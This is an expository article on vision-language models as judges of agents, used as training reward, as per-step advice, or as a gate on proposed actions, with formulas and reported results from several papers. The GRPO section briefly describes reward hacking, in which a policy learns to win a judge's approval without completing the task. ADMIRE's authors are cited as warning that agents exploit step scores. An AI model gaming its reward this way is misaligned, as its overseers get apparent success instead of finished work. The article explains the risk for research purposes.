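# Vision-language models as judges of agents: reward, recommendation and action check

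## What a vision-language judge is and where it can act on an agent

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and returns text, a score or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the input). Researchers use VLMs to judge agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment, such as a robot arm that closes a tap or a program that operates a phone by touching its screen. The judge, a separate model from the agent, receives the camera image or screenshot along with the task in words and assesses how the agent is doing. Developers can use that assessment as a reward while the agent trains, as a recommendation in the agent's input at each step, or as a check that every proposed action has to pass before it takes effect.

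### How reward changes an agent

At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. An episode is one run of a task from start to end. Observations rarely show everything. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical user interfaces, lists files, network state and an app's memory among the things a screenshot can leave out. Such agents therefore choose actions based on their history as well as the current screen, and $o_t$ below covers both.

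The reward is the number an agent is trained to increase. For screen agents it is usually sparse, with 1 when the task is complete and 0 at every step before that. Hu and colleagues put the length of these runs at 50 to 200 steps. Reinforcement learning lets the agent try the task, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

Most current screen agents learn by policy gradients. The policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$, and each update follows the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,\hat{A}_t$ over the recorded steps. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result, so the update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.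 *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) found that repeating this update on the same data often changes the policy far too much. Its method, PPO, divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO with that band scored 0.82 on average, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The same objective with no limit scored −0.39. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the usual result. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops that network. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages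 of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four fail, every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Somebody has to supply an agent's reward. For some tasks, a programmer can write a fixed check, such as code that reads the alarms stored on a phone. A VLM is attractive for tasks like "fold the shirt neatly", where nobody has an easy way to write such a check.

### Two kinds of judge

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) defines the reward in general terms as a function of the task description, an image of the current state, and optional context text. Two quite different kinds of model fit this definition.

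One kind of vision-language judge embeds images and text in a single space. The standard example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and for each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowered that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with a maximum of 1.) To use CLIP as a judge, a developer embeds the goal sentence and the current image and takes their similarity as the score. Rocamonde and colleagues obtained a reward this way. CLIP outputs only a number for any picture and cannot give reasons or write advice.

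The other kind of judge answers questions in text. The developer supplies images and a prompt, and the model writes a reply that software converts into a number. For example, *Large Reward Models* (2026), on robot training, uses three kinds of reply: an estimate of progress between 0 and 1, a verdict of 0 or 1 on completion, and a comparison of two frames, in which the model briefly describes the physical difference and then gives +1, −1 or 0. The model also assigns a probability to a yes-or-no verdict, and many systems use that probability instead of the word. *Grounding the Score* (2026) turns a probability $u$ that a step is correct into a score of $2u - 1$, so 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.5, which means undecided, becomes 0.

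The accuracy of such a judge depends a good deal on what it is shown. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a VLM whether a simulated robot had closed a faucet. Its accuracy was 100% with reference frames, including a picture of the finished state, and 42% without them. Training a judge on the wrong kind of judgement also seems to hurt performance. *Vanguard* (2026) studies screen agents in which a small model drafts each action and a larger one can take over, and it includes a judge trained to grade steps of visual reasoning. That judge did worse than the larger model alone in all nine pairings of model family and benchmark.

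### One notation for the three roles

We write $J(g, o_t, a_t)$ for the judge's assessment of action $a_t$, given goal $g$ and observation $o_t$. Some judges assess only the result, not the action.

In the reward role, the assessment joins whatever reward the environment already provides:

$$r_t = r_{\text{env},t} + \lambda \, J(g, o_t, a_t)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's term counts. When the environment provides no reward, the agent learns from the judge's term alone. Liu and colleagues use a closely related formula in which the VLM gives the episode one verdict of 0 or 1, every step receives that verdict times $\lambda$, and a separate term rewards exploration. The judge influences the agent only through the agent's learned weights, so developers can remove the judge once training ends.

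In the recommendation role, the policy gets an extra input:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid o_t, h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the judge's advice for the current step, which some papers call a hint. The agent receives the advice before it chooses an action and can disregard it. The word "advisor" can also refer to a different arrangement. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), a VLM looks at recent steps from the agent's records and suggests better actions, and training then moves the policy towards those suggestions. The suggestions never enter the agent's input, so that design belongs with reward as a training signal.

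In the gate role, the agent proposes $a_t$ and the system carries out

$$e_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } J(g, o_t, a_t) \text{ is at least a threshold } c \\ a'_t \text{ or nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a'_t$ is a replacement. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a critic of this form: it takes the task, the screen, the action and the history, and returns a verdict of 0 or 1 with its reasoning. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 88.7% of the time in a sample of 200 steps. The replacement can come from the agent itself. In *OS-Oracle* (2025) the agent has to produce another action after a rejection, for up to three attempts. Or the system can have several candidates ready from the start, as in *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025), where the agent generates $k$ actions, the judge scores each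 one, and the system carries out the best. That is re-ranking, and it differs from a plain gate in one awkward respect: something always gets through, even when every candidate is bad.

Two designs are borderline cases under these definitions. *VisCritic* (2026) can rank candidate actions in advance using a predicted next screen, but its recommended mode compares the real screens before and after the action, so the check comes after the action has happened. The agent can then retry or backtrack, which can fix opening the wrong menu but is little help after sending a message. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) combines gate and recommendation. Its critic examines a proposed click marked on the screenshot, predicts the consequences, and writes feedback from which the agent should be able to work out the right action. If the critic rejects an attempt, its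 feedback becomes $h_t$ for the next one.

### An alarm for 7:00

Suppose a user tells a phone agent to set an alarm for 7:00. The agent opens the clock app and taps the plus sign, and the time picker appears with 8:30 already filled in. The agent changes the hour to 7 but not the minutes, so the screen reads 7:30 when it proposes to tap "OK".

A judge in the reward role does not stop the tap, so the phone saves an alarm for 7:30 and the run ends. The judge then receives the goal, the last screenshot and a question about whether the task is complete. It outputs "no", which counts as 0. Unlike this run, another attempt in the same training group changed the minutes, and it gets a 1. The update makes the policy more likely to change the minutes next time, but it does not correct the alarm from this run.

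A judge that recommends acts earlier. It receives the goal and the screenshot of the time picker before the agent has chosen an action, and writes, "The minutes still read 30. Set them to 00 before tapping OK." This advice is added to the agent's input. If the agent follows it, the alarm is set correctly, but the agent's weights don't change, so the same agent may well make the same mistake on the next phone without the judge.

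When used as a gate, the judge receives the goal, the screenshot and the proposed tap on "OK". It flags the tap as saving the wrong time, so the system withholds it. The agent may then propose changing the minutes, or the system may substitute that action if that alternative is available. An agent that keeps proposing "OK" will get stuck without setting any alarm.

The roles also differ in what they cost:

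| Role | Does it change the policy's weights? | Does the agent need the judge after training? | Judge calls in a 20-step run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Yes | No | 1 for a verdict on the whole run, 20 for a verdict on each step; none after training |
| Recommendation | Not by itself | Yes, unless the agent has learned to do without the advice | 20 |
| Gate | Not by itself | Yes | 20 if every action passes, plus 1 for each new proposal; $20k$ if the judge scores $k$ candidates one by one |

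The figures for reward look small because they cover a single run, and training takes many. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the other attempts in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. If an agent made 64 attempts at a task, each 20 steps long, judging every step would take 1,280 calls, while judging each attempt as a whole would take 64. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of calls further by first comparing the frames of each episode with a picture of success, which takes little compute. If no frame comes close, the system records a 0 without calling the VLM, so an episode needs at most one call. Recommendations and gates instead require calls during use, and the user waits for each one.

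### Errors, and when the verdict comes

A false positive occurs when the judge approves a failure, for example by answering "yes" when the alarm list shows the wrong time, 7:30. A false negative occurs when it rejects a success, perhaps because a notification covers the new alarm in the screenshot. For a gate, "missed bad actions" and "wrongly blocked good actions" are clearer terms.

A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error is more common. When Liu and colleagues showed their VLM images in which the robot arm was far from its position in the expert videos, it recognised 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, so as a source of reward it would have left four in five successes unrewarded. *VLAW* (2026) reports the opposite problem, with a VLM whose plain yes-or-no answers too often classed failed robot runs as successes. Counting a run as a success only if the probability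 of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 runs with human labels. A stricter threshold can only turn approvals into rejections, so it may also increase false negatives.

Under GRPO, a false positive reinforces a failed attempt as strongly as a real success in the same group. If the four attempts from before have true rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the judge wrongly approves the third, the advantages become about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. If the policy learns to produce such approvals regularly, the result is reward hacking, where the policy earns high reward from the judge without completing the task.

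A judge can supply an outcome reward, given once at the end of a run, or a process reward for each step. A judge that only reports whether the task is complete is called a success detector, and it usually supplies an outcome reward. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two kinds of reward for GRPO on written solutions. With outcome rewards, every part of an attempt gets the same advantage, while with process rewards, each part's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. In the phone example, an outcome reward of 0 for the 7:30 alarm makes the policy a little less likely to tap "OK" too early, but also a little less likely to open the clock app, which was correct. Training can separate the mistake from the correct step only by comparing many attempts. A process reward can penalise the early tap directly, but it requires 20 verdicts in a 20-step run, and a judge that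 is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 20 right in only about 36% of runs.

People disagree about how to use such a judge. Some would have it set the reward, since it is then needed only during training and the finished agent works alone. Others prefer recommendations, which come in time to rescue the current run and leave the choice with the agent. A third group wants the judge to gate actions, at least those that are hard to undo, because they object to leaving that choice with the agent. A fourth would replace the learned judge in all three roles with a fixed check wherever one is available, such as checking whether the phone's stored alarm is 7:00. These groups disagree about how often a judge errs once training pushes the agent towards whatever the judge approves, and about whether an agent learns from advice or comes to depend on it. They also disagree about whether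 one judge should hold several roles, since a judge that overlooks the minutes would reward a 7:30 alarm in training and then let the same tap through at the gate.

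## The case for letting the judge set the reward

People who want the judge to set the reward point out that writing one by hand is hard. A coded reward for cloth folding, for example, has to track many separate points on the cloth, and those points can change from one fold to the next (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *RL-VLM-F*). A simulator helps by exposing the state of every object, but the developer still has to define success in code. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of building a house, where someone has to write code that specifies which states count as a house. With a VLM as judge, the developer instead describes each task in a sentence.

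Hand-written rewards can also be wrong in ways their authors don't notice. In Sweep Into, a standard test task, a simulated robot arm has to push a cube into a hole. The official reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. Wang and colleagues trained one agent on a VLM's judgements and another on judgements computed from the official reward, and the VLM-trained agent did better. They suspect the grasping bonus caused the difference.

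The rest of the argument is that the finished agent works without the judge. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the policy acts on positions and angles supplied by the simulator, and only the judge receives images.

Setting the reward this way usually takes more work than writing a sentence, though. Wang and colleagues made the robot arm transparent in the images for some tasks so that the VLM would focus on the object. Their sentence for Sweep Into, "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole", is also fairly close to a reward function in words, because somebody had already worked out what to measure.

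### From human comparisons to VLM feedback

Learning a reward from judgements predates VLMs. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with pioneering the use of human comparisons to guide an agent. A person picks the better of two stretches of the agent's behaviour, which people tend to find easier than scoring either one. A program fits a reward function to many such answers, and the agent trains on that function while people continue to compare its newer behaviour. The drawback is that the method needs many answers, because each carries very little information.

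Researchers then tried to replace the person with a model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model to compare pieces of text, and *Motif* (2023) used one to compare written descriptions of states in the computer game NetHack. Written descriptions work poorly for a crumpled cloth, whose exact state is hard to put into words. By 2024, models were available that could avoid this problem by looking at two photographs of the cloth.

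### Similarity between a sentence and an image

The simplest VLM reward involves no comparisons and no fitting. It is the CLIP similarity that Rocamonde and colleagues used, with $\mathbf{g}$ for the vector of the goal sentence and $\mathbf{s}$ for that of the current image:

$$R(o) = \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{g}\| \, \|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

The image vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the background. To reduce their influence, the developer can add a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, for example "a humanoid robot" alongside "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let $\mathbf{b}$ be the vector for the baseline, scale all three vectors to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward becomes

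$$R_\alpha(o) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| \alpha \, \text{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\|^2$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the cosine reward again. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward depends only on the image's position along the line from baseline to goal, which may discard something relevant. Most intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than either extreme.

The main test, which didn't use the projection, trained a simulated humanoid to take eight poses, each specified by a sentence. The humanoid reached 100% success on five: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues think that CLIP can't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing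 on one leg impossible. The success rates are from the best of four training runs, and a single rater, who was also an author, labelled the results, so they are better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably.

The appearance of the scene mattered a great deal. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. CLIP learned from pictures on the internet, which look very different from an abstract figure in a checkerboard world.

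The size of the model also mattered. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel, using four CLIP models of different sizes to provide the reward. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. Yet when they compared each model's reward with human labels, without training an agent, agreement improved smoothly with size. A developer therefore can't easily predict from a reward model's steady improvement when an agent will start to learn from it.

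Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend with a different formula. Their reward compares the true goal $l$ with a set of other goals $l'$ that somebody might have asked for:

$$p(o, l) = \frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{s}_o \cdot \mathbf{g}_l / \tau\right)}{\sum_{l'} \exp\left(\mathbf{s}_o \cdot \mathbf{g}_{l'} / \tau\right)}, \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(o, l) > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

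Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula favours the best match and $\beta$ is a threshold. Comparing goals is useful because a raw similarity of, say, 0.27 means little by itself. If "open the calculator" matches the screen much better than "open the clock" and every other goal on the list, the calculator is probably open. Baumli and colleagues used this reward in a simulated house, where the agent had to find, lift and move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where it had to open apps. As the CLIP model grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, its verdicts on recorded runs became more accurate, and agents trained with the larger models also scored higher on the true reward. The prompt "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [TASK]", probably because internet captions usually describe pictures and are seldom phrased as commands.

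Wang and colleagues found that CLIP similarity was enough to solve only the easiest of their seven tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. Later methods mostly get their judgments from a VLM that answers in text, and keep CLIP as a baseline.

### Which of two images is closer to the goal

*RL-VLM-F* replaces the person in Christiano and colleagues' method with such a VLM. As the agent trains, the program stores its images. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of these images and gives each pair to the VLM with the goal sentence. The VLM first describes both images and compares them freely. The program then includes that response in a second prompt, and the VLM labels the pair 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if there is no discernible difference. The program discards pairs labelled −1. Agents did worse on three of four tasks when the VLM gave the label without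 first writing a comparison.

The labels train a reward model $r$, a small neural network that gives any single image a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that image $A$ beats image $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

and training minimises $-\ln P$ of whichever image the VLM preferred. Suppose $A$ shows a drawer half open and $B$ shows it closed, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so $P(A \succ B) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. If the VLM prefers $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training pushes the scores a little further apart. If the VLM wrongly prefers $B$, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training pushes them together, more strongly than before.

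The reward model can still learn the right ranking when some of the VLM's labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. If the VLM prefers the half-open drawer in 80% of comparisons of this kind, the loss is lowest when the formula also gives 80%, which happens at a score difference of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so the half-open drawer still gets the higher score. But if the VLM makes the same error consistently, the reward model learns that error.

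Wang and colleagues found that their comparison method did better on all seven tasks than asking the VLM directly for a score between 0 and 1. In the drawer-opening task, for example, most of the scores that the VLM gave during training were 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. The agent can still learn from a comparison between two failures which one came closer.

On six of the seven tasks, all except folding a cloth, the agents matched or beat agents trained on labels from the benchmark's own reward. When the two images showed similar progress, the VLM was less accurate or undecided. The learned reward should have risen steadily along an expert's run but had many small dips, and the agents learned despite them. Wang and colleagues used Gemini Pro as the VLM, except on the cloth task, where they used GPT-4V. Both models are from 2023.

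Ghosh and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from VLM preferences. In their experiments on doors, drawers and windows, agents trained on VLM preferences alone achieved no meaningful success. Both studies include opening a drawer in the same simulator, but they used different kinds of judge. Ghosh and colleagues used LIV, a CLIP-style model, added up its similarity scores over each 50-step stretch, and preferred the stretch with the higher total. The model was never shown the two attempts side by side. Turning noisy scores into preferences doesn't remove the noise, so I would not read their result as evidence against asking a more capable VLM to compare two images.

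The solution was to bring people back for the difficult cases. For each pair, the program compares the VLM's label with the reward model's prediction. If they roughly agree, it keeps the label. If they disagree very strongly, it treats the label as wrong and reverses it. A person labels some of the pairs in between, and the program also uses these labels to adapt the VLM to the task. With 1,000 human labels, this method did as well as PEBBLE, an earlier method without a VLM, did with 2,000. When the VLM had already been adapted to a related task, such as closing a door before closing a drawer, 500 were enough.

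### Ratings

Comparisons also have drawbacks, and *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists several. Every query must include two attempts, which roughly doubles the input. When both attempts are equally bad, the VLM may report a difference that doesn't exist. Discarding undecided pairs avoids that error but wastes the queries.

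Their method, ERL-VLM, shows the VLM one attempt at a time and asks for a rating on a short scale such as "bad", "average" and "good". To fit a reward model to these ratings, the program adds up the predicted rewards over the attempt $\sigma$ and rescales the total to $\tilde{R}$, between 0 and 1. Boundaries $\bar{R}_0 \le \bar{R}_1 \le \dots \le \bar{R}_n$ divide that range into one band per rating, and the probability of rating $i$ is

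$$P_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-(\tilde{R} - \bar{R}_i)(\tilde{R} - \bar{R}_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{-(\tilde{R} - \bar{R}_j)(\tilde{R} - \bar{R}_{j+1})}}$$

The exponent is positive only when $\tilde{R}$ lies between the two boundaries of band $i$. So the formula gives the highest probability to the rating whose band contains the total, and training moves the total towards the band for the VLM's rating.

Unlike comparisons, ratings are heavily imbalanced early in training. An untrained agent fails nearly all the time, so nearly all its ratings are "bad", and a reward model can do well by predicting "bad" for everything. ERL-VLM therefore includes every rating in each training batch and gives rare ratings more weight. It also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with the absolute difference between prediction and label. Cross-entropy puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident prediction that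 contradicts the label, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. The absolute difference is bounded, which limits that influence. Changing the loss helped more than any other change Luu and colleagues made.

ERL-VLM did better than the other methods on six of seven task groups. Its lead over *RL-VLM-F* was widest in ALFRED, a simulated household where the agent follows instructions such as cooling an object in the fridge. The ALFRED experiment allowed 1,500 queries for 20 tasks, or 75 per task, and *RL-VLM-F*, which trains on comparisons, learned almost nothing. The two methods did about equally well on a drawer-opening task in a setting that allowed 10,000 queries, so ratings seem to help most when queries are scarce.

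The researchers collected 50 human demonstrations for each task on a real robot arm, had the VLM rate them, and trained a policy on the rated demonstrations. The policy opened a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 37% for a policy trained on a success-only reward and 23% for one trained only to copy the demonstrations.

Two rating levels worked best for sweeping an object into a hole, where it is either in or out, and three worked best for a drawer, which can be partly open. Four levels gave worse results on both tasks, probably because the VLM became less consistent about where one level ended and the next began.

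### Progress estimates and verdicts

A judge can also estimate how much of the task is done. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) defines progress at frame $t$ of an expert's $T$-frame video as $t/T$. But if a VLM is shown the frames in order and asked for a percentage for each, it tends to return steadily rising numbers whatever happens in the video, because the order reveals the answer.

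Their method, GVL, shuffles the frames so that the VLM has to look at what each one shows. The VLM receives the first frame, marked as the start, followed by the others in random order, and writes a percentage for each. The first frame has to stay in place because many videos make equal sense backwards. For example, a reversed video of a drawer opening shows a drawer closing. The VLM also sees its earlier estimates as it writes, which helps keep them consistent.

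Ma and colleagues tested the estimates by sorting each video's frames by estimated progress and measuring how well that order matched the true one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets, GVL scored well on most of them and better than LIV. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt improved the estimates, even when the examples showed people instead of robots.

This measure is limited as evidence about rewards because time and progress are nearly the same thing in an expert video, while the agent that needs a reward is usually not an expert. GVL also needs the whole video before it can estimate anything, so it suits recorded runs better than live ones. Ma and colleagues therefore used it to filter datasets, detect success and weight recorded steps in training. A developer who wants a reward for each step can use the change in progress, $r_t = v_{t+1} - v_t$,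 which is a form of potential-based shaping. If the estimates are consistent, an agent that repeatedly opens and closes a drawer then gains nothing overall.

The simplest option is a verdict on success, with $r = 1$ if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold and $r = 0$ otherwise. Baumli and colleagues' formula is one version, built from similarities. Another is SuccessVQA, a 2023 system in which a fine-tuned VLM answers the question "was the task completed?" This kind of reward matches exactly what the developer wants and gives no credit for a state that merely looks promising. But the agent gets no information until it succeeds, which may take a long time if it starts from scratch.

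These forms of judgement can now be combined, and *Large Reward Models* uses three of them. Another recent approach keeps the comparisons but changes what the reward model learns from them.

### Absolute and relative rewards in VLM-AR3L

*RL-VLM-F* learns from comparisons and then scores each image individually. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an absolute reward and identifies two weaknesses in it.

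The reward model's scores drift as the agent improves, because the agent reaches states that the model has never seen, and fitting the model to those states changes its scores for old ones. Chen and colleagues scored the same expert run with a reward model saved after 512,000 training steps and again with one saved after 942,000, and the scores differed substantially. An agent that is still learning from these scores therefore has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

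The other weakness of absolute rewards is that some tasks have no consistent order of states. Chen and colleagues built a small example, RingWorld, in which the agent has to move clockwise around a loop. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are points on the loop in clockwise order, moving from $A$ to $B$, from $B$ to $C$ and from $C$ back to $A$ all count as progress. A score that rewards all three moves would need $r(A) < r(B) < r(C) < r(A)$, which is impossible. The agent trained on absolute rewards failed, while the one trained on relative rewards learned the task.

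A relative reward measures the change between two images. In VLM-AR3L, a VLM labels random pairs of the agent's images, as in *RL-VLM-F*. VLM-AR3L then uses these labels to train two models. One gives each image a score, $R_{\text{abs}}$. The other takes two images and outputs the probability that the first is closer to the goal. This second model is a Siamese network, so both images go through the same encoder before a small network compares the results.

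During training, the comparison model looks at the current image $o_t$ and the one from 16 steps earlier, since neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. It does so in both orders. Let $p^+$ be the probability it gives to the current image being better, and $p^-$ the probability it gives, with the images swapped, to the older one being better. Then

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } p^+ > 0.52 \text{ and } p^- < 0.48 \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > 0.52 \text{ and } p^+ < 0.48 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

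Swapping the order of the images catches a model that favours whichever comes first. If $p^+$ is 0.60 and $p^-$ is 0.30, the model judges the current image better in both orders, and the reward is +1. If $p^-$ is 0.55 instead, the model's two answers conflict, and the reward is 0. The program scales $R_{\text{abs}}$ and $R_{\text{rel}}$ to the same range, and the agent trains on their average, $0.5\,R_{\text{abs}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{rel}}$.

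Chen and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks. Six are short control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, straightening a rope, moving a glass of water without spilling, and three jobs for a robot arm, namely pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole and opening a drawer. On all six, VLM-AR3L and *RL-VLM-F* both reached a success rate of 1.00, so these tasks can't separate the two. The other four take place in Minecraft, where the agent sees only a first-person view and has up to 500 steps:

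| Task | CLIP similarity | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward, paid along the way | Reward for success only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fight a spider | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Milk a cow | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

The strongest single result for letting VLMs set rewards comes from the task of milking a cow. The hand-written reward had full access to the game's internal state and gave the agent credit for getting closer to the cow and again for collecting the milk. The agent trained with it succeeded 38% of the time. With VLM-AR3L, where the VLM received only images and the text "milk a cow", the agent succeeded 95% of the time. On the other three tasks, VLM-AR3L was roughly level with the hand-written reward or behind it.

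Each figure comes from 15 test episodes, five for the best checkpoint from each of three training runs. The uncertainty for *RL-VLM-F* is large, with a standard error of 0.36 on the spider task, so its true gap to VLM-AR3L could be much smaller or larger than the table shows. The gap is in the same direction on all four tasks, which is some evidence of a real difference.

### Why a trained comparison model did better than the VLM itself

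Agents did worse when Chen and colleagues replaced the trained comparison model with a simpler method, asking the VLM at every step whether the agent had made progress. This may seem odd, because all of the comparison model's information about the task came from the same VLM.

The noise argument from the drawer example is part of the explanation. The VLM's labels are often wrong, as Chen and colleagues found when they checked 100 image pairs per task, where guessing would get 50% right. With the prompt they used in training, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 91% right on balancing the pole but only 58% on moving the glass of water. The agent still learned to move the water every time. A model that fits thousands of labels at once can average out random errors, while an agent that gets each answer directly as reward receives every error in full.

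The choice of pairs may also matter. During training, the VLM labels random pairs of images from the agent's whole history, and in many pairs the two images differ clearly. A VLM that judges progress step by step has to compare images that look much alike, and Wang and colleagues found that VLMs are least accurate on such pairs. The comparison model learns from the easier pairs and then has to generalise to the harder ones. Chen and colleagues don't isolate this effect, so it remains a guess.

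Performance also dropped noticeably without the swap. Taking the difference between two absolute scores worked less well than using a comparison model, because errors in either score carry over into the difference.

VLM-AR3L also reduces the time spent on queries. It uses 50 labels per 1,000 steps, a twentieth of what a query at every step would need. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model that Chen and colleagues also tested, takes 0.38 seconds per query on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, the queries for a million steps would take about 4.4 days with one query per step, and about 5 hours on VLM-AR3L's schedule.

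Chen and colleagues ran the comparison with direct queries using Phi-3.5-Vision as the judge, and its accuracy was close to guessing on several of the tasks. Averaging helps more when labels are less accurate, so with a much more accurate VLM, the trained comparison model's only remaining advantage might be its lower cost. Even the strongest judge in the study, Gemini 2.0 Flash, dates from December 2024.

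### Rewards for each step of a computer-use agent

Computer-use agents mostly train on outcome rewards, and advocates of process rewards think this wastes most of what happens during a run. A run of 100 steps yields one bit, and a GRPO group in which every attempt fails gives the policy no learning signal, even if one attempt was one tap away from success.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, accept this argument but distrust the usual remedy of having a model score each step. They object that such scores can be biased, that agents can learn to exploit them, and that they may reward valid but pointless actions. Their method, ADMIRE, gives partial credit for milestones instead.

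Once the agent has succeeded at a task, a language model reads the record of that attempt and writes the milestones, an ordered list of key points such as "Search button clicked". When a later attempt finds a better route, the language model revises the list. At each step, a small text-embedding model compares a description of the agent's action with only the next milestone, so the agent can't skip ahead. If their similarity is above a threshold, the milestone counts as reached, the agent receives the similarity as its reward for that step, and the program moves on to the following milestone.

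What happens to these rewards depends on whether the run succeeded. In a successful run, only the steps that reached a milestone earn the extra reward, so that the policy doesn't learn to repeat detours that happened to precede a success. In a failed run that reached $k$ of $K$ milestones, every step earns

$$R_{\text{mil}}(t) = \frac{k}{K} + \begin{cases} \zeta \, r_t^{\text{mil}} & \text{if step } t \text{ reached a milestone} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

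where $r_t^{\text{mil}}$ is the similarity and $\zeta$ a fixed weight. The program adds this to the reward for success and a penalty for badly formatted actions. The weight on milestones shrinks as training goes on, which leaves the outcome to dominate in the end.

In the alarm example, suppose the milestones are opening the clock app, tapping the plus sign, setting the hour to 7, setting the minutes to 00 and tapping "OK". The run that saved an alarm for 7:30 reached three of the five, so each of its steps earns at least 0.6. An attempt that never found the clock app earns 0. The two failures no longer earn the same reward, and the policy can learn from the difference. The method is still rather coarse, because the base reward of 0.6 goes to every step of the run, including the premature tap on "OK".

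Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on an emulated phone. They also tested the agents on MobileMiniWob++, which they had not used for training. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Training reward | 3B model, AndroidWorld | 3B model, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B model, AndroidWorld | 7B model, MobileMiniWob++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
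| None (base model) | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Process | 27.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

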